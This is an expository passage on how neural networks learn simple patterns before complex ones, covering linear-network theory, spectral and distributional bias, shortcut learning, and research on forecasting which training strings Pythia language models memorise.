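The third sense, few directions, has the most complete theory, which comes from linear networks. A linear network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, turns an input $x$ into the output $W_2 W_1 x$. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the second layer does not let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

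The analysis starts with a table of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns, each of which links a group of inputs to a group of outputs. Every pattern has a strength $s$, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. Let $a$ be the strength the network has learned so far, which starts near zero and should end at $s$.

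For a single pattern, the network behaves like two weights in a row, $u$ in the first layer and $v$ in the second, so $a = uv$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - uv)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \tau \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s - uv)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so $a = u^2$ and $da/dt = 2u\,du/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

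$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

The factor $(s - a)$ is what remains to be learned, and it slows learning down near the end. The factor $a$ slows learning down at the beginning. It appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight, so while both weights are tiny, neither gets much of a push. The result is an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

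Here $a_0$ is the strength at the start. Setting $a = s/2$ and solving for $t$ gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from 0.001, the time is $\ln(3999)/8 \approx 1.04$ for the stronger and $\ln(999)/2 \approx 3.45$ for the weaker, in units of $\tau$.

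| Share of the pattern learned | Time for $s = 4$ | Time for $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76τ | 2.35τ |
| 50% | 1.04τ | 3.45τ |
| 90% | 1.31τ | 4.55τ |

When the network has learned 90% of the stronger pattern, it has learned only about 1.4% of the weaker one. The loss drops, plateaus and then drops again.

Under the same conditions, a single-layer network learns every pattern at the same relative speed and reaches the halfway point of each at about 0.69τ. The order therefore comes from having two layers, even though the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the patterns. If both patterns start from a millionth instead of a thousandth, their halfway times become 1.90τ and 6.91τ, which are twice as far apart.

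Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the solution to how children learn categories. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. One of the paper's examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose a network has to learn that all four grow, that the animals move, that the plants have roots, and that each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The pattern shared by all four is the strongest, at $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The split between animals and plants has strength $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and the splits between bird and fish and between tree and flower each have strength 1. If each pattern starts at strength 0.001, the network has half learned the shared pattern at 1.49τ, the split between animals and plants at 2.15τ, and the two finer splits at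 3.45τ. For a while it distinguishes animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon, so it partly predicts flying for both. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children hold between stages of learning.

A researcher can calculate the strengths from the data before training starts, so this theory predicts both the order and the timing of learning, and simulations match the predicted curves closely. The theory assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, that the learning rate is small enough for the steps to blend into a smooth curve, and that the loss is the squared error. It also assumes that the starting weights are small, balanced between the layers and lined up with the patterns, so that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Correlated inputs can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether the correlations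 line up with the distinctions the network has to learn.

No practical language model or image classifier meets these conditions. Still, a nonlinear network with several layers, trained on a larger collection of plants and animals, separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Simon and colleagues list several factors that theorists have found strengthen the tendency to learn one pattern at a time: smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights. Developers control all of these settings, but the evidence for their effects comes mainly from simplified networks.

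### Why smooth functions come first

A linear network cannot represent a curve, so it cannot explain spectral bias. For that, theorists use the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far training on one input changes the output for another:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists the slope of that output with respect to each weight. If two photographs of cats have similar slopes, $K$ is large for that pair, and a step that raises the "cat" output for one also raises it for the other.

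Suppose the weights move so little during training that the slopes hardly change. Then $K$ stays fixed, and with the squared error the network's mistakes on the training examples, collected in a list $e$, follow

$$\tau \frac{de}{dt} = -K e$$

where $K$ is now the table of values for all pairs of examples. Two examples are enough to see the effect. Let $K$ be 1 for each example with itself and 0.9 for the pair, because the two inputs lie close together. If the output is too low by the same amount for both, the two corrections reinforce each other, and the error shrinks at a rate of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. If it is too low for one and too high for the other, the corrections nearly cancel, and the rate is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The network therefore learns the average of the two values 19 times as fast as the difference between them.

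The numbers 1.9 and 0.1 are the eigenvalues of the table. With thousands of examples there are thousands of eigenvalues, each belonging to a pattern of errors that shrinks at its own rate. The larger the eigenvalue, the faster the errors shrink. Errors that keep the same sign over a wide region of inputs tend to have large eigenvalues, while errors that flip sign between neighbouring inputs have small ones, so the network learns slowly varying functions first.

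The linear network can also be described by its kernel. For a single pattern the kernel is $u^2 + v^2 = 2a$, so the equation $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s-a)$ describes a kernel that grows as the network learns. Because of this growth, the network learns patterns one after another, whereas with a fixed kernel they would all start improving at once, at different rates.

A fixed kernel lets theorists predict how well such a network will do on new data, and it ties the bias to the architecture, which determines the slopes. But weights stay nearly fixed only in special cases, such as extremely wide networks whose output weights shrink too slowly as width grows. Simon and colleagues explain that these "lazy" networks do not learn features, meaning that their internal response to an input barely changes during training. Real networks do learn features, so the theory tends to overestimate how much data they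 need. μP, the set of scaling rules that lets developers copy learning rates to wider models, uses smaller output weights, which prevent very wide networks from becoming lazy.

The scale of a network's output can decide which kind of training takes place. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the three correct directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. There is recent evidence that language models come close to this lazy state during fine-tuning, so the kernel theory may describe post-training better than pretraining.

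### Image classifiers learn averages before details

The distributional bias is easier to test on full-sized networks, because a researcher can build data with chosen statistics. Refinetti and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They used three imitations of the training set. The first consisted of random images with the same averages and covariances as each class, which look like coloured smudges to a person. The second came from image generators trained on one class each. The third came from a more powerful generator and looked the most realistic.

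They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on the real photographs and on each set of imitations, always from the same starting weights, and tested every version on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, training on the smudges worked as well as training on photographs. Training on the second set worked as well for about 1,000 steps, and training on the third for about 2,000. So for the first 50 steps, even the network trained on real photographs probably used little beyond averages and covariances.

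The order was the same in four other architectures, including a small two-layer network and a vision transformer. To check whether the order was a side effect of random starting weights, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. This network learned faster but in the same order.

However, networks do not move cleanly from learning one order to learning the next. The two generated datasets probably differ in their third- and fourth-order statistics, yet the networks trained on them remained equally accurate long after the one trained on smudges had fallen behind. At that stage a network may use only part of the information in the higher orders. Equal accuracy is also indirect evidence of what networks have learned, since two networks can score the same for different reasons.

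Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. They reasoned that if a network relies only on low-order statistics, giving an image of one class the averages and covariances of another should make the network classify it as the other class. Removing all higher-order information should also not reduce the network's accuracy.

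Early in training, both were largely true. In one test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures so that the range of values at each position matched a different class. A person would still recognise the original object. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of a run of 65,536 steps, the networks tended to pick the class that the statistics came from, most strongly at around step 512. When the edit also changed the covariances, one network chose the new class for more than 40% of the pictures after about 1,000 steps. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network that still recognised the original objects would choose the new class even less often.

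In the second test, the networks classified artificial images that had the right averages or covariances and no other structure. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with only the right averages than on images with the right covariances. On some datasets, certain networks briefly classified images made of independent random pixels more accurately than real photographs. Accuracy on the artificial images later dropped, often to below chance. The exceptions were very simple datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where averages and covariances alone are enough to draw a recognisable digit. Network size made very little difference.

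These tests are stronger than a comparison of accuracy curves because they change the statistics and watch the network's answers change with them. Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason for the order. For a single input value $x$ with mean $\mu$, the average loss over the data is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

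The first term depends only on the mean, the second on the variance and the third on how lopsided the data is. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the higher powers tend to be small, and the formula also divides them by rapidly growing numbers. At the start of training, the loss therefore depends mostly on the lowest-order terms. Training then changes the derivatives $L''$ and $L'''$, and the later terms begin to matter. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it assumes that the loss is smooth and that these derivatives are not too large at the start.

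### Language models pass through word counts

We can compute averages for text, as for pixels, if we represent the token at each position as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in the place assigned to that token. The average of these lists gives the frequency of each token. The average product of the entry for "the" at one position and the entry for "dog" at the next is the frequency of "the dog". Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, the statistics of order $n$ in such lists are the frequencies of groups of $n$ tokens, which linguists call n-grams. A single token is a unigram and a pair is a bigram.

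If the distributional bias holds for text, a language model should match single-token frequencies first, then pairs, then triples. Belrose and colleagues generated random text from the single-token frequencies in Pythia's training data, and more text from the pair frequencies, and measured the loss of Pythia's checkpoints on both. The loss reached its low point earlier on the single-token text than on the pair-based text, and both low points came between steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, still within the first 1% of training, as the models' predictions came to depend on structure that the random text lacked. Later in training, the loss on such text fell again, at least in the larger models, probably because they had become able to estimate a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

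Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed the same sequence through 1,418 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to words in sentences it had not seen in training with the words' n-gram probabilities in the training data. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by pairs, triples, and groups of four and five words. As the models came to match longer groups, their match with shorter ones declined, and the decline was greater in larger models.

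To find out whether the sequence depends on the transformer architecture, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models with 130 to 169 million parameters, using six seeds each for a transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. This suggests that the early sequence comes mostly from the data and the task of predicting the next word. A developer could count n-grams before a run and expect the model's predictions to follow them in the same sequence.

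Such a forecast would cover only a small part of what people want to know. Michaelov and colleagues also found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities, the highest value across many checkpoints. The models may not compute these quantities, since any good predictor of text will give high probabilities to words that usually come next. The remaining variation may also contain much of what makes a large model useful.

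Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights responsible for the word-pair stage. They searched trained models for a small set of weights that could still predict the next token from the current one with all other weights in the layers set to zero. They found such a set in every model they tried, up to about a billion parameters, and it had about 10 million weights regardless of model size. In the largest Pythia model they studied, 0.17% of the weights (not counting the embeddings) were enough to produce predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with true pair frequencies. Most of these weights were in the first layer's MLP.

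In that Pythia model, this small network performed best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had most resembled pair frequencies. The model thus kept learning about word pairs after its predictions had started to move away from pair frequencies. The small network was still present at the end of training, but it was less compact. The best 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the last step, perhaps because the model had reused some of them for finer predictions.

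Removing the small network from a finished model severely damaged the model, but by Saphra's tailbone argument, damage alone does not show what a structure is for. Chang and Bergen also found sets of weights that imitated pair frequencies in untrained models with random weights, especially when they added the input and output tables of a trained model. Those sets were weaker, but their existence means that the search itself creates part of the match. The stronger evidence is that the match improves with training and that the small network changes the model's internal vectors in the same way as the full model does.

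### An order that nobody forecast

Researchers unexpectedly saw an orderly sequence of learning in OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Biderman and colleagues report that when Ahdritz and colleagues examined OpenFold's checkpoints in 2024, the model seemed to learn the dimensions of space one after another. Its early predictions resembled the final shape flattened into fewer dimensions in a way that kept nearly as much of the shape's spread as possible.

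This closely resembles the linear network, which first learns the direction that accounts for most of the data. But OpenFold is a deep nonlinear model, and nobody has shown that the conditions of the linear theory hold for it even approximately. Biderman, who also worked on OpenFold, and colleagues list it as an open problem, asking which theory of simplicity bias applies, if any, and whether someone could have used it to predict the sequence in advance. So far the sequence does not meet the tests for a forecast, because it was observed after the run.

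### When a network never reaches the complex pattern

In all these cases the network eventually learns more complex patterns. A network may not do so if a simple pattern already gives the right answer on nearly all the training data. For example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a classifier can separate water birds from land birds by the background and ignore the bird. It will then misclassify a duck on a lawn as a land bird. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It can also lead a model to treat groups of people unequally.

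*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to the extreme form of simplicity bias, in which networks completely ignored a complex feature even though it was just as useful as a simple one. The standard demonstration uses collages that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. During training, either half is enough to determine the correct label. At test time, researchers randomize one half and check whether the network can still classify the collage from the other.

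Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, ran this test on an ordinary fully connected network, which relied entirely on the digits. When only the photograph revealed the label, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The photographs contained enough information to predict the label, but the network didn't learn to use them because learning the digits had already reduced the loss.

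To change this preference, Teney and colleagues changed the network's activation function, the nonlinear operation each unit applies to its result. Most networks use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, or a smoother variant. Teney and colleagues instead had a program design the function, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines so that it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the current function. An outer loop then adjusted the heights of the points so that the next network would do better on data it had not trained on. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, which kept the function from fitting a single run.

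For the collages, they designed one function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs. Each shifted the network towards the intended half, with no change to the training data. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. A developer would have to stop training early to keep the benefit.

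The gains were larger on other kinds of problem. Teney and colleagues tried arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. Networks with ReLUs often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones, a delay called grokking. With a designed activation function, the network learned the task about ten times as fast and the delay almost disappeared. A single function designed for 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLUs. On 16 datasets of ordinary tables, where neural networks tend to do worse than decision trees, networks with designed functions matched the trees.

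### When the bias helps

The same experiments show where simplicity is an advantage. On four standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the designed functions were hardly better than ReLUs. A search that began from a ReLU ended very close to the GELU, a smooth variant that developers already use widely. Teney and colleagues conclude that years of trial and error on image tasks have produced networks whose bias suits those tasks. In tables, by contrast, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a network biased toward smooth functions has difficulty learning such jumps.

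The same images can require more or less complex functions, depending on the task. When Teney and colleagues trained networks to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy fell and the designed functions clearly helped. The better networks also computed more complex functions, with complexity measured as the total rise and fall of the output along a straight path between two training examples. For ordinary classification, accuracy did not depend on this measure.

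These results bear on a dispute about the source of the bias, which many researchers have attributed to gradient descent. Teney and colleagues attribute it mainly to the architecture, citing earlier work in which networks with random, untrained weights already computed simple functions. Their own experiments support this, since changing the activation function changed the preference even though the training method stayed the same. But training also affects the bias, because in the collage experiments the preference for digits returned as the run went on. The experiments used small fully connected networks, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether large models with other components would benefit.

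Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a different answer to the question of when simplicity helps: it depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as the problem of sending someone the correct labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then, for each example, corrects whatever the rule gets wrong. The total cost of a rule $p$ on $N$ examples, leaving out the randomness that no rule can remove, is

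$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example. A network, according to this account, picks the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.05. Their total bits over $N$ examples are equal when $1800 = 0.25N$, or at 7,200 examples. The network should learn the shortcut with fewer examples than that and the intended rule with more. A third rule, which relies on obscure details of the training images, takes 20,000 bits and wastes nothing, so it has the lowest total above 360,000 examples. If those details are different in the real world, a developer with a million examples will get a less reliable model than one with 100,000. The preference for simplicity is therefore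 harmful when data is scarce, because it favors the shortcut, but protective with more data, because it delays the switch to the third rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A small watermark at the edge of the image was reliable during training, but using it required memorising many patterns. As the theory predicts, networks given more data switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermark in the other. The first switch needed less data when the colour clue was weaker, and the second needed more data when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

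This is one of the few results on simplicity bias that predict a number as well as an order, but making the prediction takes a lot of computation. No one can calculate the length of a rule's shortest description, so Marty and colleagues estimate it by training networks on data in which only one clue is useful and measuring how many examples they need. A rule counts as simple if a network learns it quickly. The theory is therefore close to the claim that networks tend to learn what is easy for them to learn, although it makes a more specific prediction about the size at which they switch. The method also requires the researcher to know all the candidate clues in advance and separate them, which is possible with coloured digits but hard with web text. Real networks also switch gradually, using a mixture of clues near the switching point.

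### Choosing the data

For a language model, the mix of training sentences can matter as much as their number. Many grammatical rules have a surface shortcut that usually gives the same result. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", the main noun of its subject. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would wrongly write "is" here, but it would be right on the many simpler sentences where the main noun is also the nearest. Qin and colleagues trained models in 2024 on data with different levels of grammatical complexity, and Biderman and colleagues report that the composition of the data determined whether the models learned rules based on sentence structure or surface shortcuts.

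This gives developers a more direct means of control than the activation function, because they already choose their training data. It also fits the compression account, in which training stops favoring a shortcut once enough examples contradict it. A correction to the simplest patterns may have to come near the start of a run. Refinetti and colleagues cite Achille and colleagues (2019), who found that when the data had certain defects early in training, especially in its low-level statistics, later training could not make up for them. The sensitivity to data also limits what researchers can conclude from a single model, since another trained on a slightly different mix of sentences may learn a different rule.

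## Forecasting what a language model will memorise

A language model learns patterns that many sentences share, such as word counts and grammatical rules. It can also memorise a particular passage, like a paragraph of a software licence or someone's phone number, and reproduce it word for word. A developer who could forecast which passages a model will memorise could remove private or copyrighted ones from the data before an expensive training run. Researchers can forecast roughly how much a model will memorise, but they are much worse at forecasting which passages.

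### What counts as memorised

Most studies define memorisation by extraction. A string from the training data is k-extractable if a model, given the k tokens just before it, continues with exactly that string. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a training sentence that reads "Their email address is me@alice.com". If the model writes the rest of the sentence when given the first three words, the rest is 3-extractable, counting each word as a token. The model always picks the most probable token, so the result does not depend on chance.

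The memorisation score also gives credit for partial matches:

$$\text{score}(M, N) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the training text, $G$ is the text the model generates, $M$ is the length of the prompt and $N$ is the number of tokens compared. The term in the sum is 1 if two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training text continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, including the full stop, so the score is 0.7. A string counts as memorised only if its score is 1. The score compares tokens by position, so one extra word near the start can make the score very low even if the model reproduces everything after it correctly.

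In the usual test, $M$ and $N$ are both 32, and researchers check only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. Running a model over all of its training text would take about a third as much computation as training it.

In the largest Pythia models, far more strings score exactly 1 than would if a model had a fixed chance of getting each token right. But when *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) retested strings from a published list of those that Pythia had memorised, 10 to 20% no longer met this cut-off. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

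Extraction can also flag a string as memorised when the model didn't need to store it. A model that can do arithmetic will complete a sum from its training data whether or not it has memorised that sum. A second definition, counterfactual memorisation, avoids this by comparing how well the model predicts a string with how well it would have predicted the string without training on it. A model trained without the string usually doesn't exist, so researchers have to estimate its performance.

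### Why models memorise, and what

Some memorisation may be necessary. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) summarises Vitaly Feldman's 2020 argument about classifiers. Many categories in real data have only a few examples. A network trained on only one photograph of a rare bird cannot learn which features are typical of the species, so the best it can do is store the photograph and compare new ones with it. Preventing memorisation would therefore reduce accuracy on rare categories.

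Feldman's argument applies only partly to text that a model reproduces verbatim. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, point out that the passages language models memorise are generally not the rare cases Feldman had in mind. A model can also learn a rare fact without being able to reproduce the sentence that stated it.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort memorised strings into three groups:

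- Recitation: the string has at least six duplicates in the training data, like a Bible verse or a software licence.
- Reconstruction: the string follows a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers, so the model can produce it from the pattern alone.
- Recollection: the string is neither heavily duplicated nor a simple template.

They chose six duplicates because the model's loss best distinguishes memorised from unmemorised strings at about that number. Among heavily duplicated strings, the two groups have nearly the same losses.

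Recitation accounts for most of the memorised strings at every model size. But recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of the strings memorised by the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 11.34% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Recollection's share also grew during most of the largest model's training run, so repeated exposure to popular passages cannot be the only reason that memorised text accumulates. This matters for privacy because a person's details may appear online only a few times.

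Prashanth and colleagues then predicted which strings a model had memorised, using a separate regression for each group. This worked better overall than a single regression for all strings, though many of the strings it classed as recollections had not been memorised. The factors that mattered differed between groups. More duplicates made a rare string more likely to be memorised, but made little difference once a string had more than five. Rare words made recollection less likely. An unusual prompt made both recitation and recollection more likely, perhaps because it pointed to only one continuation. However, one of the inputs was how well the trained model could predict the text, so the regressions are more useful for explaining what a finished model has memorised than for forecasting what a future one will.

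### How much a model can store

The total amount a model memorises is easier to forecast. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a string carries 704 bits and $N$ strings carry $704N$ bits.

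A model that has memorised a string gives it a high probability, and a string with probability $p$ can be compressed to about $-\log_2 p$ bits with the model's help. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. For example, if a string takes 704 bits without the model and 104 with it, the model holds 600 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. Each model memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size the total stopped growing, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity.

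Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A billion-parameter model should therefore hold about 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes), enough for about 5 million of the random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable, so each token takes fewer bits to store. At a loss of 2 nats, it takes about 2.9 bits, and the model would have room for about 1.2 billion tokens. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so a model of this size could memorise only about 0.4% of them, even if it used all its capacity to do so.

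The models in these experiments had at most 20 million parameters, so the figure for a billion is an extrapolation. It may also be too low, since gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go into storing the strings.

To measure memorisation of real text, Morris and colleagues counted the bits a model saved in encoding it, minus those that a reference model trained on much more text could save from general knowledge of language. Models stored individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to rely more on patterns that passages share. When the dataset was large and free of duplicates, the models completed training strings no more often than strings they had never seen, so general knowledge of language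 could explain every training string they completed.

The same experiments also produced a forecast, made before the training runs it covered, of how well membership inference attacks would work. In such an attack, someone uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the attack's success to results from small models. They then used it to calculate the amounts of training data at which the attack on larger models would score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack actually scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98 on one with about 124 million. The forecasts of 0.75 were the least accurate because the score changes fastest in that range. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the attack will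 do no better than guessing on an average passage, but it doesn't predict whether a particular unusual passage is at risk.

### Forecasting particular strings

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues made the first attempt to forecast what a language model will memorise, using two simple methods. A developer can train a small model on the same data and assume that the large model will memorise the same strings, or stop partway through the large model's training and assume that the finished model will have memorised the same strings as that checkpoint.

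They judged the forecasts by precision, the share of predicted strings that the final model memorises, and recall, the share of strings memorised by the final model that the forecast predicted. The table gives results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with training compute estimated from each model's approximate size and the amount of data it had seen.

| Basis of the forecast | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
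|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
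| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model memorises a string, the large one nearly always does too, but the large model also memorises many strings that the small one does not. A developer who wants to keep private text out of a model therefore needs a test with high recall, one that catches most of the strings the large model will memorise. A false alarm leads the developer to abandon or change a cheap test run, whereas a missed string can end up in an expensive finished model. Suppose the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise 1,000 private records. A test with the smallest model would miss 803 of them, and a test with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which costs more than half as much to train as the largest, would still miss 205.

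With similar amounts of compute, the smaller models had better recall than the checkpoints. However, Biderman and colleagues cite the 2023 study in their 2026 position paper as showing that checkpoints are the better predictors. An early draft of that 2023 study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and the table gives the corrected figures. The comparison is still not exact, since the checkpoint tests covered only the first 23 million sequences.

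Neither method analyses the text itself. Better statistical tools have not made whole strings easy to predict. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network on the internal vectors of finished Pythia models to predict which tokens the models would reproduce correctly. Its predictions were right for roughly 80% of tokens. But even with access to the finished model, it got every token right in at most 10.9% of 16-token continuations and 6.4% of 32-token ones.

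### Signals inside the run

Eichin and colleagues looked for earlier signs in the gradients. Their method splits the change in a string's loss at each training step into contributions from different sources: each passage in the batch, momentum carried over from earlier batches, and weight decay. The contribution of one source is

$$\Delta\text{loss} = -\,\lVert \Phi \rVert \; \lVert u \rVert \; \cos(\Phi, u)$$

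Here $\Phi$ lists the slopes of the string's loss with respect to each weight, averaged over the step, and $u$ lists the amounts that the source subtracts from the weights. The formula has three factors:

- Sensitivity, $\lVert \Phi \rVert$: how strongly the string's loss reacts when the weights move.
- Update size, $\lVert u \rVert$: how far the source moves the weights.
- Alignment, $\cos(\Phi, u)$: whether the movement lowers the string's loss (positive), raises it (negative) or has no effect (zero).

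If a model has two weights and slopes $\Phi = (3, 4)$, its sensitivity is 5. An update $u = (0.06, 0.08)$ has size 0.1 and points in the same direction as $\Phi$, so it lowers the loss by $5 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.5$. An update of $(0.08, -0.06)$ is the same size but leaves the loss unchanged, because its two effects cancel. An update of $(-0.06, -0.08)$ raises the loss by 0.5, and the model partly forgets the string.

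Eichin and colleagues applied this to 128 strings for each Pythia model: 64 memorised strings, half recited and half recollected, and 64 controls that the model had not memorised. EleutherAI did not save the optimiser's internal state with the checkpoints, so the team simulated one update at each checkpoint, without momentum, on a batch in which they had placed the strings.

In the billion-parameter model, a recited string's own update aligned with its loss at 0.3 to 0.4 for most of the run, compared with about 0.25 for recollected strings and 0.18 for controls. From about step 256, updates from the rest of the training data raised the loss on recited strings but hardly affected the loss on recollected ones. This suggests that recited strings need repetition because other text keeps overwriting them and the model has to relearn them. Other text interferes little with recollected strings,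 so they can survive with few repetitions.

The losses of memorised strings also separated from those of the controls within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. Eichin and colleagues therefore tried to use a single early checkpoint to classify each string as memorised or control, with a linear formula that they tested on strings left out of the fit. At step 10,000, or 7% of the run, loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy and loss combined with the new measurements gave 90.6%. The gain was larger for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. Loss alone is less informative in large models because their losses on unmemorised strings are also low.

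### From 128 strings to a training corpus

With 128 strings, the difference between 84.4% and 90.6% is only eight strings, 116 correct instead of 108. A more serious problem is that half the test strings were memorised, whereas very few strings in a training corpus are.

Suppose that 1% of a million strings will be memorised, and that the classifier is right about 90.6% of the memorised strings and 90.6% of the rest. It correctly identifies 9,060 of the 10,000 memorised strings. It also wrongly flags 9.4% of the other 990,000, which is 93,060 strings, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. If only 0.1% of strings will be memorised, about 1% of its warnings are correct. A forecaster who always answers "not memorised" would be 99% accurate in the first case and 99.9% accurate in the second, but would have a recall of zero in both.

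The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the warnings to be right in the first case. The test cannot measure a rate that low, because it had only 64 unmemorised strings and a single false alarm would give a rate of 1.6%. The true rate might be lower than 9.4%, since half of the unmemorised strings were heavily duplicated, which probably makes them harder to tell apart from memorised ones than typical text is. It might also be higher, because the team had removed code, repeated phrases and strings with many digits, which a developer would have to deal with.

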